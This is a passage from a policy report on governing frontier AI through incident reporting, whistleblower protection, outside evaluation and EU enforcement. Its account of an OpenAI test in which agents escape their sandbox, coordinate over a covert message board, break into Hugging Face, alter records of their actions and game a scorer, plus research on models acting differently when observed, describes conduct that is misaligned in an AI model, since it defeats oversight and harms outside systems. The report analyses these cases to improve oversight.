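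Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will learn little from anonymised totals, because so few companies train models of this size that a useful description could easily identify the developer.

Overseers also need staff who can understand the reports. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, New York's office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, although staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the law. The state has since added capacity. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will help review developers' frameworks.

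### Answers to an authority's questions

An authority that can demand information from a developer does not have to wait for the developer to recognise an incident. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services this power. The attorney general can sue a large developer, and a court can then compel it to produce evidence, but only once the state already suspects a violation.

New York goes further by requiring large developers to name three people whom officials can contact and to pay the new office's costs through a levy. The office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A developer that fails to file its registration statement faces an additional penalty of $1,000 a day. The EU's AI Office can demand documents directly and fine a company that gives misleading answers.

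### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face.

The first signs came in May, when the agents began using an internal file service to send each other messages. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel, recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At this point nobody outside the company knew, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code required anyone to disclose the traffic, because nothing they count as an incident had happened. A duty to report near misses would have covered the traffic only if someone had recognised it as a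 near miss. An internal rule to pause the test until somebody had explained the traffic would have been more useful.

In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the file service, according to OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. If a law had required OpenAI to report any escape from its restrictions within 72 hours, and to suspend the tests in the meantime, the attack might never have reached Hugging Face. The suspension would have mattered more than the report, because an official reading about an outage might not have seen the danger either.

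The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. No reporting deadline can help when the company that must report does not know about the incident. Only better monitoring or a more secure test environment would have changed what happened that weekend.

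On 16 July, Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by autonomous agents, advised users to replace their access credentials and stated that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face could not identify the model or its developer. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Neither company yet knew that the attack had come from OpenAI. Forlini dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July.

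Few companies run agents this capable, so an authority with the power to question developers could have asked each of them on 16 July to search its records for connections to Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have found the answer before 20 July. The delay mattered because, according to Axios, the agents were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's own test environment on 19 July.

That day an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in the investigation. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

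Counted from 20 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the European one on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI's announcement came before all three, so none of these deadlines would have forced the company to make it sooner.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI had to report the incident to California. There were no known injuries and no sign of $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. It arguably does, because the agents had altered records of their own actions and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not the company's monitoring. The RAISE Act would have raised the same doubt had it been in force. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one unless the company or the state reveals it. The European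 code would have fitted the attack better, but it is uncertain whether it applies to a research prototype that OpenAI had never released, and the Commission could not fine companies for breaching these duties until 2 August.

The public then waited more than a month for a full account. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. A few days later, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Forlini contrasted it with the short list OpenAI had offered.

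OpenAI's 37-page report appeared on 26 August, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that, contrary to a common account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the exercises.

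This was unusually deep access for outsiders, but OpenAI set its limits. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the public still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the signals missed in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. A law setting out what a final report must contain and when it is due would have helped most at this stage. The European code comes closest, with updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

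OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to look. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed similar behaviour. This is good evidence that reporting can prevent harm beyond the original incident, because a developer that learns what went wrong elsewhere knows what to search for.

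### Staff who speak out

Employees can reveal what a company has overlooked or prefers to hide, but they risk their jobs. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, tell the employee each month what they have done about the report, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it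 would have acted the same way without the report.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer who maintained OpenAI's file service had noticed the strange traffic in May and written to the attorney general, SB 53 might well not have covered her. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but unexplained traffic does not necessarily break any law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes straight to a journalist.

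New York dropped specific whistleblower protection and a requirement for outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Federal whistleblower statutes in the United States cover only particular subjects, such as securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

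The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. The directive protects employees, contractors and former workers. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act. But it applies to reports of breaches of the law, whereas SB 53 also covers dangers that are legal. A researcher in San Francisco could send evidence to Brussels, but European law would probably do little to protect her if her American employer dismissed her.

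In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure that it acts as people intend). Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that these warnings come from people doing the work. The warnings show that there is concern inside the companies, but a regulator needs specific facts it can investigate, such as which test failed, when, and who decided to continue.

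### Paperwork and security weaknesses

Both states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model on the initial form. This is not much of a burden, which weakens the objection that reporting duties produce paperwork and not safety. A more serious worry is that a company could comply fully and tell the state very little.

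Early reports will also contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face first reported what it knew, added a detailed timeline later in July, and then corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what role other organisations played. The first notice was still useful because it let users replace their credentials immediately. Both American laws allow developers to amend a report, but neither requires them to when they learn more.

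Another objection is that a report can show attackers where to strike. The California Legislature gave this as its reason for keeping reports confidential. Hugging Face avoided the problem by fixing the weakness before describing it. Regulators could similarly receive details at once and publish them after the repair. Confidentiality does not fully solve the problem, because a government office that stores descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses becomes a target itself. The objection supports better security and delayed publication more than it supports silence.

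Developers have a stronger complaint about duplication, because a company may have to report one event to several states on different timetables. Congress could solve this without weakening the duty to report, since California and New York both let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead. Congress could also remove the state rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have preempted state laws on incident reporting, and that the company has promised to rewrite parts of it. They consider self-reporting inadequate without an expert public agency behind it.

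Neither state requires developers to report near misses such as those OpenAI had in May. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

AI oversight could borrow from aviation's system of confidential reporting. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not punish them, removes their names and circulates the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI version would cover far fewer companies, so it could not promise them the same anonymity, but regulators could still be lenient with a developer that reports unexplained behaviour in its models early.

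## Outside evaluation: who tests, who pays and who publishes

Outside evaluation gives the public a source of information about a frontier model other than the company that built it. Long company reports are a poor substitute. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outside evaluator can choose differently, as long as the developer does not also control the evaluator.

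### The course of an evaluation

Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer of Heron, wants an outside opinion before releasing the model in June. Three organisations could do the work, but one criticised Northlake's last model, so Northlake hires one of the other two. If developers avoid their harshest critics in this way, they will get more favourable reports even when every evaluator writes what it believes.

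Northlake then decides what the evaluator may see. It could offer three weeks of access instead of three months. It could also keep Heron's safety filters switched on, so that the evaluator would measure the filters and learn little about the model underneath. Too much material can also make problems hard to find. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

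Even with generous access, outside evaluators have to take a lot on trust. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave both the full draft and the redacted one to METR, one of the two organisations that later analysed the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) could therefore draw on material that the public never saw. But the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and a developer determined to game the review could probably have done so.

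If Northlake knows in advance which 40 networks the evaluator will use in its tests, it can train Heron to leave those networks alone. Heron would then get an excellent score, but the score wouldn't show how it behaves on any other network.

Northlake reads the evaluator's draft findings and comments on them. This can make the report more accurate. Northlake may point out, for example, that someone had left the password on two of the 12 networks Heron broke into, so the fair figure is 10. But at the same meeting it may also ask the evaluator to move the figure to an appendix and call the ability "limited". An evaluator hoping for another contract in the autumn has a reason to agree, and readers of the final report won't know what the draft said.

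Northlake may also control publication. A contract can give it a veto or a long review period. A report that appears in August is too late to help a hospital that needed to repair its systems before June. Northlake also decides what to do about the findings, and it can release Heron unchanged unless a law or a contract provides otherwise.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an evaluator comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

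Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the board on 473 plants and randomly selected 233 of them for new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central pool at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent technicians then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

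Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59 per cent. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The rules made the difference, because auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest at the plants with the new rules.

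The economists introduced random assignment, central payment and the re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the effect. Adopting only one of them would probably have a smaller effect.

The lesson about incentives applies to AI, because an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has the same reason to please its client. Central payment would be easy to copy. New York already charges large developers a levy for its AI office, and a similar levy could pay evaluators. A second team could also re-check some of the tests on Heron by repeating them, if Northlake had kept the same version of the model and gave both teams the same access.

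Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas AI has a few very large developers and few organisations able to test their models. Evaluators also specialise, so an expert in biological weapons could not replace an expert in hacking. Still, choosing at random between even two qualified evaluators would give a developer the stricter one half the time.

The biggest difference is in measurement. An auditor in Gujarat took a sample from a chimney and compared the reading with a legal limit. Nobody has a comparable instrument or an agreed limit for the danger of a frontier model, so two honest evaluators may disagree, and a re-check that gives a different answer does not prove that the first team lied. Evaluators may also face a different temptation. METR is a non-profit whose policy has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it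 has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its staff are concerned about AI and work on its risks, so they might be more inclined to exaggerate a danger than to hide one. Re-checks by people with other views would help with that bias too.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and companies are unlikely to trust each other's promises to do so unless outsiders can check them. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that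 Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, but he gave no terms.

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story, explains that this dispute over terms is hard to resolve because the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, an unusual training method could be both Northlake's main advantage over its rivals and the reason Heron is so good at hacking.

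On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

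According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can demand redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. This right to object is a safeguard because a company that hides an embarrassing finding risks a public accusation, but outsiders cannot tell who is right without reading the redacted passage. An investor writing in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold.

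The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key only gave access to models that were already public. A team that can read a frontier developer's internal files would be a much more attractive target.

Under the strict definition of independence, METR is only partly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic cannot silence it on the most important matters, and requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. But Anthropic chose METR, and because the arrangement is voluntary, no law prevents Anthropic from ending it. Amodei and Anthropic both make a comparison with banks, but METR lacks the legal backing that bank examiners have. The examiners who work inside large banks come from public authorities that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot remove them.

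Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, of which METR has the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Redaction would keep dangerous details about weapons out of print without giving Anthropic a veto over the conclusions.

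Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also befriend them and find it awkward to accuse them of recklessness. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A developer could reduce this danger by rotating the evaluators every year or so, but it would lose people just as they had learned where to look. That loss may be acceptable if only part of the team is replaced at a time.

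### The FRONTIER Act

A law could make evaluation compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the most detailed federal attempt. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI supports it, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill was a variation on it.

The bill contains two separate checks. One is an annual audit of any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has access to all the records, staff and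 systems it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read records on the premises and restrict note-taking. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receives the full text.

The other check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must also retain an "independent verification organisation", an evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary. It judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate, a much more demanding test than whether the developer keeps its promises. Its review includes models that the company uses only internally, and it reports at least every six months.

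The evaluator sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften a draft before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has another seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The public gets a redacted report, and federal and state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad.

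Like Gujarat's reforms, the bill includes re-checks, since the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to validate an earlier one, but it leaves out random assignment and central payment. A developer could still look for a lenient evaluator among those licensed. The bill tries to prevent this by revoking an evaluator's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than it seems, because a catastrophe may come years after a lenient report, while a client unhappy with a strict one can leave the next year. Licensed evaluators would also be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

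Under the bill, precautions are "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard raises a democratic problem because weighing benefits against risk is a political judgement, and the bill leaves much of it to private organisations that the developer hires. Regulations could narrow these organisations' discretion, for instance by setting a maximum tolerable probability of mass death, and elected politicians could at least debate that figure.

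A developer that refuses access or fails to respond to a report faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill does not directly penalise a developer for not making a recommended repair, although the Under Secretary's regulations may require some repairs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the danger is imminent. The Secretary would not have to act on an evaluator's warning. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable if the Secretary again finds an imminent risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day.

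The checks would take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first evaluator that October, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to retain one, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until the spring of 2029.

The original bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan, its lead Democratic sponsor, has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also broaden the rules on reporting incidents. Developers would have new duties to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to create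 its own successors with little human involvement) and to have it audited. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes. A bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so Trahan will probably have to introduce the new version in the next House, where Democrats will have a majority.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation covering audits and embedded evaluators. He noted that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged similar steps.

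### Audits under state law

Illinois has its own frontier-safety statute, SB 315, which adds outside audits to the kind of transparency duties that California and New York impose. Trahan's office lists it among the state laws that the original FRONTIER Act targeted. The revised version would preserve any part of the Illinois law that is stricter than the federal rules.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, the state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and systems. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those that met a body's standards would gain a defence in court if someone later sued them over an injury or damage to property. Each body would inspect what its approved plan specified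 and report every year to the attorney general and the legislature. A developer that failed to meet the standards would lose its certificate and its defence, but could go on selling the model.

This offers companies something they want, which may be more effective than a small fine, but the cost falls on victims. If Heron shut down a hospital while certified, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from Northlake, even if the certifier had missed an obvious flaw. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to attract a developer is to make the certificate easier to get. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but would first have to discover that it was lax.

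AB 1405, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of people and firms that audit AI systems, let anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would leave other laws to settle who hires an auditor, what access the auditor gets and what happens after a bad result. A register cannot make an audit independent if the developer still chooses the auditor, but it would make it easier to find out whether a firm had repeatedly given good reviews to models that later went wrong.

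### Government testing institutes

Governments have also become evaluators. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own, which is part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers' fees. Their staff can also use secret information about weapons and hostile states that a private evaluator would not see.

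The institutes get access to unreleased models by agreement. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported the first American agreements in 2024, which promised access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their results about four weeks after it. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, and that testers got around its safeguards to obtain answers it should have refused. Models have since advanced far beyond this one.

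Voluntary access can lead to quick repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. By combining them, an attacker could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. It had a strong incentive to do so, because the repair cost little and the weaknesses endangered its own customers.

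The institutes are in a weaker position when a finding would cost a developer money. They cannot order a delay, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions can offer less time or information with the next model, so they have some reason to stay on good terms. Open models are an exception because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. In 2025, CAISI tested several from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers. The institutes also answer to ministers, who could close them or tell them to study something else. A government that backs a national champion may not welcome a public report on that company's failures.

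| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | Access | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic selects, and rules out financial dependence on itself | Similar to internal risk staff, with some exclusions | The public, after narrow redactions | Publicity |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer selects and pays | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | Under Secretary in full, public in part | Possible penalties for breaking the developer's own framework |
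| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluator | Developer selects from licensed evaluators and pays | Unredacted material on request | Developer and Under Secretary at once, public in part | A required response; referral to the Secretary of Commerce if danger is imminent |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Developer applies to an approved body | Depends on the body's approved plan | Attorney general and legislature, through yearly reports | Loss of certificate and legal defence |
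| Government institutes | Government pays, developer agrees to take part | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer and government, public if the institute publishes | Nothing binding |

### Models that behave differently under test

All of these arrangements depend on a capable and honest evaluator being able to discover what a model will do. Krywko reports on research that makes this doubtful. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

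This could be a particular problem for embedded evaluators. A model may be most careful around someone who tests it from inside the company, on company hardware. Neither central payment nor random assignment would help, because every evaluator would honestly record the same misleading result.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Overseers probably need both tests before release, which can provoke rare and dangerous behaviour, and samples of real use, which can show whether the tests were realistic.

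The timing of an evaluation also matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were using a research prototype that OpenAI had not released, so an evaluation scheduled for just before release would have come too late. An embedded outside team might have seen the strange traffic in May. The team might also have misunderstood it, as OpenAI's own engineers did, but outsiders whose only task is to look for problems have less reason to dismiss it and continue the test.

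### Six people and a large company

Evaluators are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else will understand what that role involves. Evaluators, like regulators, must compete with developers' salaries to hire such people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from the security industry. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and would treat its findings as those of a pilot project. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

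Whether six people are enough depends on what they are looking for. Suppose they can read a random tenth of a company's safety records. If the company skips a required test 20 times, the chance that they see at least one instance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If it skips a test once, the chance is 10 per cent. A small team can therefore tell fairly well whether a company routinely follows its own rules. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei describing a similar job, in which evaluators check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. The same team would probably miss a single disastrous exception unless an employee told them where to look, which is a good reason to insist on METR's private interviews.

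Compulsory audits would increase demand for evaluators faster than anyone could train them. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by reserving its harder check for the largest developers and by asking Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to report each year on whether there are enough licensed evaluators and how independent they are. Another risk is "regulatory moats", rules so expensive to follow that they protect large companies from new competitors. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warns of these moats and notes that most of the industry's proposals cover catastrophic risk and could miss harm to civil rights. The paper is mentioned in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

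### Findings that nobody has to act on

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote that paper and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports her view. The pollution board could shut a plant down, and the worst polluters, who had most to fear from an honest report, made the largest cuts. The same four economists later published a second experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), in which the board inspected some plants much more often than usual. Compliance rose only slightly, because the extra inspections were unlikely to lead to punishment. They fell on plants more or less at random and found fewer extreme violators than the board's own targeted visits did, and the board kept its heavy penalties mainly for extreme cases.

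Findings can change what developers do even without penalties. OpenAI repaired its agent within a day because it wanted a safe product, and Anthropic searched its own records after another company's failure became public. Publicity can also drive away customers and staff. These pressures work best when the repair is cheap or the danger is easy to explain to outsiders. They are much weaker when a developer would have to give up six months of revenue over a risk that its executives sincerely think the evaluator has exaggerated. In that case the evaluator can publish its disagreement, but only someone with legal authority over the developer can force it to hold the model back.

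## What governments can order today

A European Union law lets a public authority take a frontier model off the market. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its government used export rules to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Britain has no frontier AI law either. China can keep a chatbot from the public until its developer has registered it with the state.

### The EU's sequence of powers

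The AI Act puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, notes that companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began.

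Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must say why it is asking and set a deadline.

Under *Article 92*, the Commission can test a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. In July 2026 the Commission spelled out what it can demand in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its evaluators can get the same access as the developer's employees, including to the model's weights, and the developer may have to switch off any logging that would record what they did. Without those logs, the hypothetical Northlake could not train Heron to pass the evaluators' particular tests.

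The Commission may hire outside experts for this work. It chooses them, and it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. These experts would therefore be more independent than METR's team at Anthropic.

The third power, under *Article 93*, allows the Commission to "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word "request" is misleading, because a developer that refuses can face a fine. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares these commitments to those in EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without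 a finding that they broke the law.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, denies access for an evaluation or refuses to take a required measure. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

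This sequence could take years, so the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Even then, the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

Others can start the process. National regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if a majority of its members agree, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Members of the public can complain to a national regulator, although the Future of Life Institute thinks it is unsettled whether they can complain about a model or only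 about a product built on one.

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office does the daily work, but it is not a separate agency. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring* shows that the Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission. The Act gives the powers to the Commission itself, so the office has no legal right to fine OpenAI against the commissioners' wishes.

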